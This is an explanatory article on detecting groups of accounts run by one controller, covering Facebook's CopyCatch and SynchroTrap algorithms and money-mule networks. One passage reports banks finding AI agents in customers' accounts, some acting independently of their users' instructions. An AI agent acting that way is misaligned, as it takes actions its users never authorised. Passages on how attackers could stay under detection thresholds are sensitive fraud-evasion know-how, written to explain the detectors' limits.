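# Lockstep and synchronized-behavior detection: finding many accounts run by one controller

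## What is lockstep behavior, and why would one controller produce it?

Lockstep detection, or synchronized-behavior detection, is a family of methods for finding groups of accounts that one party secretly controls on a service such as a social network, a shopping site or a bank. Analysts look for accounts that act on the same targets, or from the same machines, at nearly the same times, and infer that a single controller runs them. The controller is the person, group or program that decides what the accounts do, regardless of whose names are on them.

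The best-documented systems come from Facebook, where engineers and university researchers built CopyCatch to find fraudulent "Likes" and then SynchroTrap to find a wider range of abuse. *Quick survey of graph-based fraud detection methods* (Irofti, Pătrașcu and Băltoiu, 2019) covers related methods for detecting auction fraud, fake product reviews and money laundering.

### Six accounts and four payees

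The table below is an invented example. It holds one week of payments from six bank accounts to four payees.

| Account | Payee W | Payee X | Payee Y | Payee Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 09:12 | – | Wed 18:40 | Fri 12:05 |
| 2 | Mon 14:03 | Tue 10:31 | – | Thu 16:20 |
| 3 | – | Tue 19:47 | Wed 08:15 | Fri 21:10 |
| 4 | Mon 14:06 | Tue 10:29 | – | Thu 16:24 |
| 5 | Tue 11:50 | Thu 13:22 | Sat 10:02 | – |
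| 6 | Mon 14:01 | Tue 10:34 | Sat 17:45 | Thu 16:19 |

Each row looks ordinary on its own. Every account makes three or four payments, at reasonable hours, to payees that other customers also pay, so an investigator who opened the file on account 4 would have no reason to keep reading. Reading down the columns shows that accounts 2, 4 and 6 paid W within five minutes of each other on Monday, X within five minutes on Tuesday and Z within five minutes on Thursday. Apart from these three, no two accounts paid the same payee within four hours of each other.

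Accounts 2, 4 and 6 are suspicious because they repeatedly paid the same payees at about the same time. Shared payees alone would not have been enough to raise suspicion. Accounts 5 and 6 also have three payees in common, but they paid them on different days or many hours apart.

If two unrelated customers each pay the same payee at a random minute of the week, the chance that their payments fall within five minutes of each other is about 10 in 10,080, or one in a thousand. The chance that this happens for each of three shared payees is about one in a billion. Real coincidences are far more common, partly because people tend to pay at lunchtime and on payday. A bank with ten million customers also has about fifty trillion pairs of accounts to compare. A detector should therefore require several accounts and several shared targets before it raises an alarm.

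Lockstep behavior is a strict pattern in which a group of accounts acts on the same targets within the same short time windows. Loose synchrony is a weaker pattern in which accounts repeatedly take similar actions at roughly the same times, but their actions don't all match exactly.

Real groups can look a lot like the invented one. In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, which introduced SynchroTrap, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) plotted a week of photo uploads by 450 malicious Facebook accounts and by 450 randomly chosen accounts that Facebook had never flagged. The malicious accounts' uploads formed bands on the plot and came from a handful of internet addresses that the accounts switched among during the week. The normal accounts' uploads were scattered across the week and came from much more varied addresses. Facebook had caught the malicious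 accounts because they advertised diet pills, so their synchrony was not simply a result of how Facebook found them.

A second plot shows 1,000 accounts from a 7,000-account campaign to inflate follower counts on Instagram. The whole group repeatedly followed the same users at around the same time, then went quiet. The researchers picked both cases to motivate their design, so the plots don't show how many controlled groups behave this way.

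### From the table to a graph

Detection starts with a log of actions, in which each entry must include at least an account, a target and a time. The target would usually be a payee in a bank's log, and might be a Page, a photo or another user in Facebook's. Cao and colleagues also recorded which site function each action belonged to and the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Some companies also log an identifier for the phone or computer.

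One can draw such a log as a bipartite graph, which has two kinds of node and links only between different kinds. In the example, the six accounts are nodes on the left, the four payees are nodes on the right, and each of the 19 payments is a link labeled with its time. Accounts 2, 4 and 6 and payees W, X and Z form a block in which all nine possible links exist. Within this block, the three links to each payee have nearly the same time. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) represents Facebook this way, with users on one side, Pages on the other and the time of each Like on the link, and searches for blocks of this kind.

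The nodes on the right can be IP addresses or devices instead of payees, and a shared machine then appears in the same way as a shared payee. How much this adds depends on what the institution recorded. Shared IP addresses were a vivid signal in the diet-pill accounts, but they were useless in the five years of Indian retail-banking data used in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*. Ahmad and Deodhar (2026) dropped the IP field because two thirds of its entries were empty and the rest were nearly unique to each transaction.

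### Who is behind the accounts

Computer scientists use the term *Sybil accounts* for accounts that pass as separate people but have one controller. The term comes from *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's 2002 paper on computer networks with no central operator. Douceur distinguished the *entity*, the real party at the other end of a connection, from the *identity*, which is all that the other participants perceive. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents many identities.

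Suppose a network tests newcomers by making each one solve a hard puzzle. Douceur proved that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can pass as ρ participants. This limit holds only if all the identities have to solve their puzzles at the same time. If the tests happen one after another, the attacker can reuse the same computer for each and pass as any number of participants.

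Douceur's remedy was a trusted authority that certifies identities. Banks do something similar when they check documents before opening an account. But the check establishes who holds the account, and someone else may run it.

AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, defines a *money mule* as someone who moves illegally acquired money on behalf of someone else. The mule may or may not know where the money came from. A mule network is a set of mule accounts that the same criminals use together. The accounts often have real, separate, properly documented holders. Ahmad and Deodhar point out that a mule's transfers look normal one at a time (a deposit the size of a salary, a debit the same day, a cash withdrawal), but the network is visible in the counterparties and addresses its accounts share.

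Some mules operate their own accounts and follow instructions. Others surrender their banking credentials, cards and security tokens, or sign a power of attorney, and the criminals run the accounts directly. *Illicit Financial Flows from Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2023) describes both arrangements. It is a joint report by FATF (the international standard-setter on money laundering), Interpol and the Egmont Group (a forum of national financial intelligence units).

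The Singapore Police Force's *24 Persons To Be Charged For Suspected Involvement In Scam-Related Money Mule Activities* (2026) covers both people who allegedly received or transferred funds themselves and people who allegedly sold their accounts or gave their online-banking credentials to strangers. In the force's notice from the previous month, *Five Persons To Be Charged For Suspected Involvement In Money Mule* (2026), one man was allegedly promised 1,500 Singapore dollars for each of three bank accounts and 6,000 for his login to Singpass, the national digital identity, but was not paid. Criminals used the Singpass login to open five more accounts in his name.

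The two arrangements should look different to a detector, though this is an inference that these sources did not measure. Recruited people have their own phones, home connections and working hours. Each has to read a message and act on it, which causes a delay. FATF, Interpol and Egmont Group say this delay traditionally hindered mule networks, but that instant messaging has greatly reduced it. Recruited people should therefore act on the same targets, but only at roughly the same times, and they should rarely share a device.

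Someone who runs fifty accounts directly has no such delay and may use one device for all of them. In a Singaporean case in the joint report, syndicates used digital identities that 147 people had given up to open and control accounts remotely. Analysts found a network of 276 accounts at eight banks through shared transactions, device identifiers and contact details.

### Why the accounts would move together

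Attackers often have all their accounts act at once, though they don't have to. Cao and colleagues "speculate" that the reason is economic, and their hypothesis has two parts.

Lockstep behavior comes partly from *resource constraints*. Machines cost money, whether the attacker buys them, rents them from a cloud provider or infects other people's. An infected machine may go offline or get cleaned up, and a rented one usually costs more the longer it runs. People also have to create or steal the accounts and then maintain them. Attackers therefore tend to run many accounts from a few machines in a short time, which leaves shared IP addresses and bunched timestamps in the log.

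*Mission constraints* come from the customer. Much of this abuse is paid work, and Cao and colleagues cite jobs on the marketplace Freelancer that ask for a set number of Facebook friends or Likes within a set number of days. Because the customer chooses the target and the deadline, every account used for a job has to friend or Like the same target by the same date.

Beutel and colleagues also explain why the same accounts keep appearing together on new targets. Facebook's defenses make accounts hard to steal or fake, so spammers have to reuse the few they have. Suppose 20 customers each order 10,000 Likes from a seller. A user can Like a Page only once, so each order needs 10,000 different accounts. The seller can use the same 10,000 accounts for all 20 orders or find 200,000 accounts and use each once. Reuse is much cheaper, but it produces the dense block that an analyst can find in the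 graph.

The argument also applies fairly well to money laundering. Accounts cost money, as the Singaporean cases show, and FATF, Interpol and the Egmont Group note that some mules lend theirs only for a limited period. Launderers also face a deadline because the bank may freeze the funds, so they move the money quickly. FATF's *Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2026) reports that a growing number of schemes include mule networks and bought accounts from the outset.

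The evidence for the hypothesis is circumstantial, however. The diet-pill accounts used few IP addresses, which fits the resource explanation, and the Instagram accounts followed the same users in batches, which fits the mission explanation. But neither Facebook paper measured what a controller spends. Both plots also show groups that the company already knew about, so the sample might exclude more patient controllers with more machines.

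If the hypothesis is right, accounts act in sync because their controller is short of resources. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, can now hold credentials and move money. One agent with many accounts would be a single controller, but it is an open question whether it would face the same shortages. In June 2026, American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reported that a payments executive at the US bank Truist had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank would attribute their activity to anyone but him. By October, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected such agents inside customers' accounts. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) cited sources at several banks who said that agents had acted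 independently of their users' instructions.

### Labels, patterns and errors

One of the two broad ways to build a detector is *supervised* learning, which trains a model on labeled cases. Ahmad and Deodhar had 94,063 accounts, including 2,488 that investigators had confirmed as mules, and trained a model to tell the confirmed mules from the rest. Supervised learning can pick up signs that nobody thought to specify, but Cao and colleagues warn that classifiers trained on known malicious features may miss accounts whose features are new.

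The other way, *unsupervised* detection, is to describe a suspicious pattern in advance and search for it without labels. CopyCatch and SynchroTrap both work like this. Beutel and colleagues had little choice when they built CopyCatch, since no record existed of which individual Likes were genuine. The weakness of this approach is that innocent people can produce the same pattern.

Either kind of detector makes mistakes, and four numbers describe them. Ahmad and Deodhar report that their model found nine in ten of the mules in its test data. Applied to 100,000 accounts, their published rates give roughly these counts:

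| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mules | 2,340 | 260 | 2,600 |
| Innocent accounts | 487 | 96,913 | 97,400 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all accounts that are bad (2,600 of 100,000, or 2.6%). *Recall* is the share of bad accounts that the detector flags (2,340 of 2,600, or 90%). The *false-alarm rate* is the share of innocent accounts that it flags (487 of 97,400, or 0.5%). *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that are bad (2,340 of 2,827, or 83%). Accuracy is not useful here, because a program that flagged no accounts would be right 97.4% of the time.

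Precision depends heavily on prevalence, so a detector with a low false-alarm rate can still flag mostly innocent customers when mules are rare. If recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same but only 100 of the 100,000 accounts are mules, the detector catches 90 of them and flags about 500 innocent customers, and precision drops from 83% to 15%. Such low prevalence is realistic. Ahmad and Deodhar mention a Norwegian bank's data in which it was well under one percent.

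Recall is the hardest of these numbers to trust. Even in labeled data, it covers only known mules, and some accounts labeled innocent may be mules that nobody has caught. Without labels, investigators can estimate precision by inspecting a sample of the flagged accounts, as Facebook's security team did for SynchroTrap, but they can't use that sample to estimate how many accounts the system missed.

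## How does CopyCatch find accounts that hit the same targets together?

CopyCatch searches for blocks like the one that accounts 2, 4 and 6 formed with payees W, X and Z. Whoever runs it first chooses three numbers: n, the smallest number of accounts that counts as a group; m, the smallest number of targets they must share; and Δt, which sets how close in time their actions on a target must be. Beutel and colleagues define an [n, m, Δt] *temporally coherent bipartite core* as a set of accounts and a set of targets that meet four conditions:

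- There are at least n accounts.
- There are at least m targets.
- Every account acted on every target.
- Each target has a center time, and every account acted on that target within Δt of it.

The last condition requires all the actions on a given target to fall within a matching window of width 2Δt. With n = m = 3, the three accounts in the invented payments table form a core if the window is five minutes wide, but if it is four minutes wide, the detector finds nothing.

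A controller could escape this strict definition by having each account skip one target, so Beutel and colleagues add a tolerance, ρ, between 0 and 1. In a *near* core, each account only has to match a share ρ of the targets, and different accounts may miss different ones. An action outside the window counts as a miss. With 25 targets and ρ = 0.9, an account has to match at least 23.

### One window per target

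Each target has its own time window, and the windows can be far apart. Facebook's patent on the method, *Detection of lockstep behavior* (filed in March 2013 and granted in July 2015), gives the example of three users who all Like Page A at around 6:30 p.m. on December 15 and Page B at around 1:30 p.m. on February 15. The users count as acting in lockstep because they Liked each Page at about the same time, even though they Liked the two Pages two months apart.

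CopyCatch uses a separate time window for each Page, so a group can't escape it just by waiting between Pages. Suppose m is 5, and a seller of Likes uses all its accounts on four Pages in January and on a fifth in July. CopyCatch still counts the January Likes in July, so the fifth Page completes the core. A simpler detector that used one window for the whole group, such as a single week, would find at most four shared Pages.

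CopyCatch gives each target its own time window, so its definition covers any core that fits inside one common window and many that don't. It can only connect actions recorded in the same log, though. The Facebook data in the experiments covered periods from weeks to several months, and if a group waited longer than that between actions, the earlier ones wouldn't count. A longer log also gives unrelated people more chances to hit the same targets at about the same times, so it may need a higher m.

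### Searching for a core

CopyCatch starts with a guess and improves it, because there are too many combinations to check them all. Even 1,000 accounts can form about 3 × 10⁴¹ different groups of 20. The general problem of finding the largest block in a bipartite graph is also NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

A guess consists of a set of targets and a center time for each. These determine the group, which is every account that matches at least ρm of the m targets. The guess's score is the total number of matching actions by those accounts. Accounts below the threshold don't affect the score, since most users aren't part of any attack.

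CopyCatch takes its first guess from a random Like, which supplies one Page and one time. Beutel and colleagues could have started from users whom Facebook's other systems already suspected, but they thought this would build in assumptions that attackers could exploit. The program then alternates between two updates.

- The *center update* keeps the targets fixed. For one target at a time, it looks at actions slightly outside the current window, sorts them by time and slides the window to the position that captures the most.
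- The *target update* keeps the accounts and times fixed. It replaces a target if another one matches all the accounts that the old one matched and at least one more.

The patent includes a small example table showing when four users Liked four Pages in 2012. Facebook lets the window length vary from Page to Page, which the original definition doesn't include.

| | Page A (24 hours) | Page B (10 hours) | Page C (36 hours) | Page D (36 hours) |
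|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | Nov 10, 06:30 | – | Dec 12, 21:30 | Sep 10, 05:30 |
| User 2 | Nov 10, 05:30 | Dec 11, 14:00 | – | – |
| User 3 | Nov 10, 21:30 | Dec 11, 04:30 | – | Sep 10, 16:00 |
| User 5 | – | Dec 10, 06:30 | – | – |

The search begins with Pages A, B and C and users 1, 3 and 5. Both Likes for A fit in its window, and so does the only Like for C. Users 3 and 5 both Liked B, but 22 hours apart, so only one of those Likes counts, and the total is 4. Replacing user 5 with user 2 raises the total to 6, because user 2 Liked A on the same day as the others and B within ten hours of user 3. Replacing Page C with Page D then raises it to 7, because user 1 Liked both C and D but user 3 Liked only D. Users 1, 2 and 3 now each match at least two of the three Pages.

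Neither update can lower the score. The center update moves a window only if the score rises, and the target update keeps every existing match. The number of Likes is finite, so the score can't rise forever, and the search must stop at a *local maximum*, a guess that neither update can improve. There may be a bigger group elsewhere in the data, but this doesn't matter much because Facebook wants to find every attack, and each one should be a local maximum that some starting point leads to.

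The published pseudocode doesn't quite match this proof. It picks the window position whose accounts have the most matches in total, and it ignores accounts that the move pushes below the ρm threshold. If ρ is less than 1, such a move can lower the score, so a careful implementation should compute the full score before moving a window.

### The version for billions of Likes

This search handles one guess at a time, which is too slow for a site of Facebook's size. Beutel and colleagues wrote a second version for MapReduce, a framework that splits a job across many computers. In each round, the *map* step compares every user's Likes with all the current guesses and assigns the user to those that fit. The *reduce* step then updates each guess by setting each Page's center to the average time of the matching Likes, ranking the Pages by how many assigned users they match, and keeping the top m.

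Centering the window on the average time takes only one pass over the data per round, but the algorithm is no longer proven to converge, because the average can be a bad center. Suppose four accounts Like a Page at hours 0, 0, 0 and 10. A ten-hour window centered on hour 5 includes all four. Their average is hour 2.5, and a ten-hour window centered there ends at hour 7.5, so it misses the last account. Facebook therefore ran the program for a fixed number of rounds.

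In a test of CopyCatch with 1,000 starting points, the combined score leveled off within a few rounds. The running time roughly doubled when the data grew from 760 million Likes to 10.4 billion. Searching from 5,000 starting points took only a little more than twice as long as searching from 100.

### What a greedy controller can get away with

Suppose that CopyCatch found every core. How much could a controller still do? Beutel and colleagues consider a "greedy" attacker, who takes the targets one by one and uses as many accounts as possible on each. They illustrate it with n = 20, m = 5 and a one-week window. (Facebook kept its real settings secret.)

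Let the attacker have N′ = 1,000 accounts and M′ = 100 Pages to promote. All 1,000 accounts can Like the first four Pages at once, because a core needs five. From the fifth Page on, only 19 accounts can act together, because a twentieth would complete a core. The same 19 accounts can Like everything. The total is

(m − 1)N′ + (n − 1)M′ − (n − 1)(m − 1) = 4,000 + 1,900 − 76 = 5,824,

where the last term avoids counting the 19 accounts' Likes for the first four Pages twice. There are 100,000 possible Likes, so the attacker gets less than 6% of them. Four Pages have 1,000 Likes each and the other 96 have 19 each. (The paper's prose gives slightly higher limits of 5 Pages per account and 20 Likes per Page, but its own formula leads to 4 and 19.)

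After that, each of the 96 Pages can gain at most 19 Likes in any one week. At that rate, it would take about a year to bring them all to 1,000 Likes each. Beutel and colleagues call this *multi-user rate limiting*. Across 1,000 accounts, the limit averages fewer than two Likes per account per week, which no social network could impose on each of its ordinary users.

The rule limits how many accounts can converge on the same targets, but not how many accounts one controller can have or how much they do in total. Suppose the attacker divides 988 of the accounts into 52 teams of 19 and gives each team its own 100 Pages. The accounts could make 98,800 Likes in the same minute without forming a core, because no 20 of them share a target. This strategy wouldn't work for selling 1,000 Likes on a single Page, but it could suit a controller who needs only a few accounts per target, perhaps someone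 moving money.

### The best attack is unknown

Greedy attacks are a natural case to study because they resemble how sellers of Likes fill orders, but they are a poor strategy for the attacker. If each of the 1,000 accounts instead Liked each of the 100 Pages with probability 0.3, all in the same minute, each Page would get about 300 Likes. The total of about 30,000 is five times what the greedy attack produces.

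Yet it almost certainly creates no core. Any five Pages have on average only about 2.4 accounts in common (1,000 × 0.3⁵), and a core needs 20. There are about 2.5 × 10⁴⁹ ways to choose 20 accounts and five Pages, and each choice is a complete block with probability 0.3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵³, so the chance that even one core appears is at most about 0.13%.

The tolerance ρ reduces how many Likes a random attacker can safely make, but not to the greedy figure. If four matches out of five are enough to count, the attacker has to cut back to about 15,000 Likes to be similarly safe. Random choices still do far better than the greedy strategy Beutel and colleagues analyzed, so an attacker doesn't need an optimal attack, which they rightly say is hard to find.

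In 1951, Kazimierz Zarankiewicz asked how many links a bipartite graph of a given size can have without containing a complete block of n by m nodes. The answer is the most Likes an attacker could produce in a single burst. For the example, a formula by Roman, quoted in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026), gives an upper limit of about 46,000 Likes. The worst case is therefore between 30,000 and 46,000 of the 100,000 possible Likes, but nobody knows the exact number.

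Mathematicians have exact answers only for special cases and small tables. Bhan and colleagues first solved the case of an 11-by-21 table with no complete 3-by-3 block, where the answer is 116 of 231 cells. For large graphs, even the answer's growth rate is often unknown. Yang (2026), in *Hypergraph containers with deferred constraints*, describes constructions that match the growth rate of the standard upper bound if the longer side of the forbidden block is greater than (s − 1)!, where s is the shorter side. A block of 20 accounts and five Pages falls slightly short of this condition, because 20 is less than 4!, which is 24.

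The AI model GPT-6 Astra recently found the proof in Mubayi (2026), *Sharper Zarankiewicz and Diagonal Bipartite Ramsey Bounds*, which improves the bound for graphs with at least half of all possible links. The theorem does not settle the worst case for CopyCatch. It applies only to graphs with more than 2⁸¹ nodes on each side, and it leaves the growth rate for a fixed block size unchanged.

The work by Bhan and colleagues may matter more to an attacker. Beutel and colleagues were reassured that most proofs about the problem only bound the number of links and don't show where to put them. Bhan and colleagues used language models to write programs that produce explicit arrangements, at a cost of less than $30 per table, though their tables are tiny by Facebook's standards.

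The analysis so far covers a single burst. CopyCatch's limit would be exactly Zarankiewicz's number if the time window were infinitely long, but with a finite window, a controller can eventually exceed that number by adding actions slowly.

### What the tests found

The bounds assume a perfect search. To measure directly how much the real program finds, Beutel and colleagues had to use artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They generated a graph with 38 million nodes on one side, 10 million on the other and 410 million links, and planted 20 attacks in it. They set n = 50, m = 25 and ρ = 0.9. The attacks ranged from the threshold size, 50 users and 25 Pages, to 1,000 users and 500 Pages. Each attacker acted within the window on 95% of the Pages.

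In one run from 5,000 random starting points, CopyCatch caught nearly all the attackers in the larger attacks and flagged no innocent users, but it did poorly on attacks of the threshold size.

The random starting points probably explain this. Twenty attacks of the smallest size contain 25,000 links in total, so on average only 0.3 of the 5,000 starting points should land on any of them. Twenty of the largest attacks contain ten million links, and about 120 starting points should land on those. Beutel and colleagues expected a few more runs to catch most of the attackers that the first run missed. That seems optimistic for the smallest attacks, since by this estimate it would take more than 60 runs on average to land on a given one. The estimate is rough, because a search can also reach an attack from an ordinary Like on the same Page.

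The planted attacks also had the shape that CopyCatch looks for, so the test measures how well the program finds cores but can't measure how many real attackers form them.

Beutel and colleagues ran the program 20 times on a real dataset of 3.3 billion Likes, with 1,000 new starting points each time. After the eleventh run, an average of 13% of the users caught in each run were new. They took this as a sign that the program had found most of the attacks, since later runs were mostly catching the same users again.

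This is decent evidence for large groups but very weak evidence for small ones, because random starting points rarely hit them. A group of 50 accounts that shared 25 Pages would have had less than a 1% chance of containing any of the 20,000 starting points. Groups that never form a core wouldn't appear in any run.

The evidence on precision is better. Beutel and colleagues randomly selected 22 of the clusters that CopyCatch caught in February 2013, and investigators examined them by hand. All 22 came from deception:

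| Source of the Likes | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Malicious browser extensions | 13 |
| Fake accounts | 5 |
| Stolen credentials | 2 |
| Malware in the operating system | 1 |
| Social engineering (tricking users into it) | 1 |

The sample of 22 clusters is small. Even if one cluster in eight were innocent, a sample that size would contain no innocent clusters about one time in 20. The investigators also judged whole clusters, so an innocent user in a guilty cluster wouldn't be counted as an error.

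Only five of the clusters consisted of fake accounts. Most of the others seem to have consisted of real people's accounts, whose owners were victims of a common controller that Liked Pages in their name through a browser program or a stolen password. Facebook's penalty was fairly mild. It removed part of the users' Likes from the past month and stopped them from Liking Pages for the next month.

By the time the paper came out in May 2013, Facebook was running CopyCatch regularly. The number of users it caught fell over about three months. Beutel and colleagues interpreted this as a decline in fraudulent Likes, to which Facebook's other defenses also contributed. The number could also have fallen because attackers had learned to stay below CopyCatch's detection thresholds.

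The CopyCatch paper also proposes using the method for Twitter follows and Amazon reviews, where it could compare IP addresses or wording as well as times. Facebook's patent claims cover Likes, product ratings, follows and reviews, but not payments. CopyCatch would need at least one change to handle payments, because it stores only one time for each account and target. That suits Likes, since a user can Like a Page only once, but a customer may pay the same payee every week. SynchroTrap was designed to handle such repeated actions, among other things.

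### An outside check

A later experiment gives a rough idea of what Facebook was missing. For *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms*, Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2017) created empty Facebook Pages in March 2014 and bought Likes for them from four sellers. Three delivered in bursts, one of them supplying more than 700 Likes within four hours. The fourth, BoostLikes, spread its 621 Likes over about two weeks, much as a normal advertising campaign would.

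A month later, Facebook had closed only one of the BoostLikes accounts and 73 of the accounts behind the other sellers' 3,832 Likes. This suggests that most of the accounts that sold Likes stayed open despite Facebook's defenses as a whole. It doesn't measure CopyCatch's recall, because CopyCatch's penalty was to remove Likes rather than close accounts.

Ikram and colleagues also tested a related clustering method on 3,670 of the sellers' accounts and 1,408 ordinary ones. Its precision was between 86% and 98% for the sellers that delivered in bursts, but only 47% for BoostLikes, whose accounts also Liked popular Pages and so resembled normal users. The method ignored times and sorted every account into one of two groups, so the result is weak evidence of how CopyCatch would have done. The typical BoostLikes account had also Liked only 63 Pages, compared with 1,200 to 1,800 for the other sellers'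 accounts, so a group of them had far fewer chances to reach the m shared targets that CopyCatch requires.

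## How does SynchroTrap handle looser and repeated coordination?

CopyCatch has trouble with logins because people repeatedly log in from the same IP address. According to Cao and colleagues, the computation it needs would grow exponentially with the number of repeated actions. SynchroTrap can handle the repetition and also looks for groups that are only loosely in sync. It measures how much of two accounts' activity coincides and doesn't require a group to share a list of targets.

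SynchroTrap compares accounts on one site function at a time. Accounts that upload spam photos together may do nothing else together, so comparing all their activity could hide the pattern.

### Matching two actions

SynchroTrap reduces each action to three fields, ⟨U, T, C⟩: the user, the time and a *constraint object*. It compares the times of two actions only if they have the same constraint object. For logins and photo uploads, Facebook used the IP address, since attackers have a limited number of machines. For Page Likes, app installs and Instagram follows, it used the target, since the attackers' customers choose the targets. An operator can also combine fields, for example by requiring the same target and the same IP address.

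Actions by users *i* and *j* match if

Cᵢ = Cⱼ and |Tᵢ − Tⱼ| ≤ T_sim,

where T_sim is the matching window, the longest gap at which two actions still count as simultaneous. Cao and colleagues give one hour as an example.

The program then calculates what share of two users' actions match over a longer period, such as a week. It uses the Jaccard similarity, which divides the overlap between two sets by their union:

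matches / (first user's actions + second user's actions − matches).

Suppose two accounts each log in ten times in a week from the same IP address, and six of each account's logins match the other's. The 20 logins make up 14 distinct events, six shared and four unique to each account, so the similarity is 6/14, or about 0.43. Each login can count toward only one match. Otherwise one login could match three closely spaced logins by the other account, and the ratio could exceed 1.

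For logins and photo uploads, SynchroTrap calculates this similarity separately for each IP address. For Likes, installs and follows, it adds up the matches and actions across all targets before dividing. Each user has only one Like per Page, so two users' similarity on a single Page is always 0 or 1, and one coincidence would give two unrelated users a similarity of 1.

This overall similarity also works on the invented payments table. With a one-hour window, accounts 2 and 4 have a similarity of 1 because each made three payments and all three match. Account 6 made three matching payments and an extra one to Y, so its similarity to accounts 2 and 4 is 3/4. Every other pair scores 0.

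### How long should the window be?

With a five-hour window, account 1's Monday morning payment to W matches the three payments that accounts 2, 4 and 6 made to W that afternoon. Account 1's similarity to accounts 2 and 4 rises from 0 to 1/5.

In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) linked accounts that reposted the same post within a set time window. They tested windows from ten seconds to a day on data from 14 known information operations (organized campaigns to manipulate public opinion). Short windows picked out tightly synchronized groups but missed slower ones. Lengthening the window caught the slower groups but also linked people who had independently reposted popular content. Earlier studies used windows from seconds to weeks, and the field has no agreed length.

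A fixed one-hour window also counts two logins 59 minutes apart as a full match but excludes two logins 61 minutes apart. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each match a weight that shrinks exponentially as the time gap grows. It also reduces the weight of matches on popular content, whereas SynchroTrap counts a match on a famous Page as much as one on an obscure Page.

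Their best version combined four kinds of action. Its average rank was 3.1 among 20 methods on 26 labeled datasets, on a precision measure that gives more weight to large clusters. A method that counted shared mentions in fixed windows averaged 3.4 on that measure but ranked slightly higher across all six measures. The gradual weighting therefore seems to help only modestly.

### From pairs to groups

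SynchroTrap groups accounts by *single-linkage clustering*, a standard method that starts with every account in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. The similarity between two clusters is the highest similarity between any account in one and any account in the other.

Merging clusters one at a time is too slow for Facebook, but an operator who fixes a similarity threshold in advance can skip the merging. The program links every pair of accounts whose similarity is above the threshold. The clusters are the *connected components* of the resulting graph, which are sets of accounts joined directly or through other accounts. Many computers can search for these components in parallel, and Facebook's search of a week's data took less than two hours.

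The members of a cluster don't all have to resemble each other. If account A often acts with B, and B often acts with C, all three end up in the same cluster even if A and C never act at the same time. This helps catch a controller who runs accounts in shifts.

The weakness is that one chance link can join two unrelated groups, which Stanford NLP's *Single-link and complete-link clustering* calls *chaining*. In the payments example, a five-hour window and a threshold just below 0.2 would add account 1 to the cluster with accounts 2, 4 and 6 because of one payment. Complete-link clustering avoids chaining by requiring every pair in a cluster to be similar, but a single outlier can then split a natural group.

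As chance links accumulate, chaining can suddenly join many innocent accounts into one cluster. If a million innocent accounts are linked at random and average less than one link each, the clusters stay tiny. If the average is 1.5, about 58% of the accounts fall into one giant cluster, although only 750,000 of the 500 billion possible pairs are linked. Real coincidences are less evenly scattered, but an operator still needs a threshold that leaves most innocent accounts with no links.

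### Daily and weekly jobs

Facebook split the work into daily and weekly jobs. Each daily job compares that day's actions and saves the number of matches and each user's total actions for each pair of users and each object. A weekly job adds up these counts, calculates the similarities and forms the clusters. For the two accounts with ten logins each, the weekly job would add the daily counts to get 6 matches and 10 logins per account.

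This design misses matches between actions on opposite sides of midnight. Cao and colleagues consider these rare, which is reasonable for short windows. If the gaps between matching actions are spread evenly from zero to the window length, the design misses about 2% of matches with a one-hour window and 10% with a five-hour window.

Busy IP addresses were a bigger problem, because some had more than 100,000 users a day and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of users. The program therefore cuts the day into overlapping slices, each twice as long as the matching window. With a one-hour window, slices might run from 9:00 to 11:00 and from 10:00 to 12:00. Logins at 10:10 and 10:40 fall into both slices. To avoid counting such a match twice, the program ignores any match that lies entirely in the second half of a slice, so it counts this one only in the slice that starts at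 10:00.

On a cluster of 200 machines, the daily jobs took a few hours and the weekly jobs took up to about 15 hours. SynchroTrap doesn't work in real time, so a bank that ran it on this schedule would often find a mule group only after the money was gone.

Facebook took two precautions against false alarms. It discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts, because its security team had found that almost all the users in larger clusters were malicious. It also canceled only actions that matched at least one action by every other account in the cluster. This second precaution protects the genuine activity of people whose accounts were hijacked. It also limits the damage from chaining, since an account wrongly included in a cluster is unlikely to match all the others. The owner of such an account may still have to solve a CAPTCHA.

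With a cutoff of 200, a controller could run 150 accounts in perfect synchrony and never appear in the results. In the Singaporean mule case, the 276 accounts were spread over eight banks, or about 35 per bank, so a bank would need a much lower cutoff.

A lower cutoff would make it harder to tell real groups from coincidences. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) calculates a p-value for each pair of accounts, which is the probability that two independent accounts would act at least as close together as that pair did. It then derives how low the p-values inside a group must be for one of two standard fast tests to detect that the group exists.

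Among 10,000 accounts, their formulas imply that a group of 200 stands out at a typical pairwise p-value (a geometric mean) of about 0.26, but a group of 50 needs about 0.05. Unrelated pairs average 0.37, so the group of 200 needs to be only slightly more synchronized than chance, and the group of 50 far more.

### What Facebook caught in August 2013

Cao and colleagues evaluated SynchroTrap on its results from August 2013.

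| Site function | Campaigns | Accounts caught | Not found by existing methods | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page Likes | 201 | 730,000 | 555,000 | 99.0% |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 523,000 | 99.7% |
| App installs | 74 | 164,000 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logins | 321 | 564,000 | 552,000 | 100% |
| Total | 1,156 | 2,167,000 | 1,914,000 | – |

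Facebook had no dedicated detector for app installs or photo uploads, so every account SynchroTrap caught there counts as new. In the other three functions, 87% of the accounts it caught were new. Cao and colleagues kept the results of each existing method confidential, so it is unclear how many of the Page Like accounts CopyCatch had also found.

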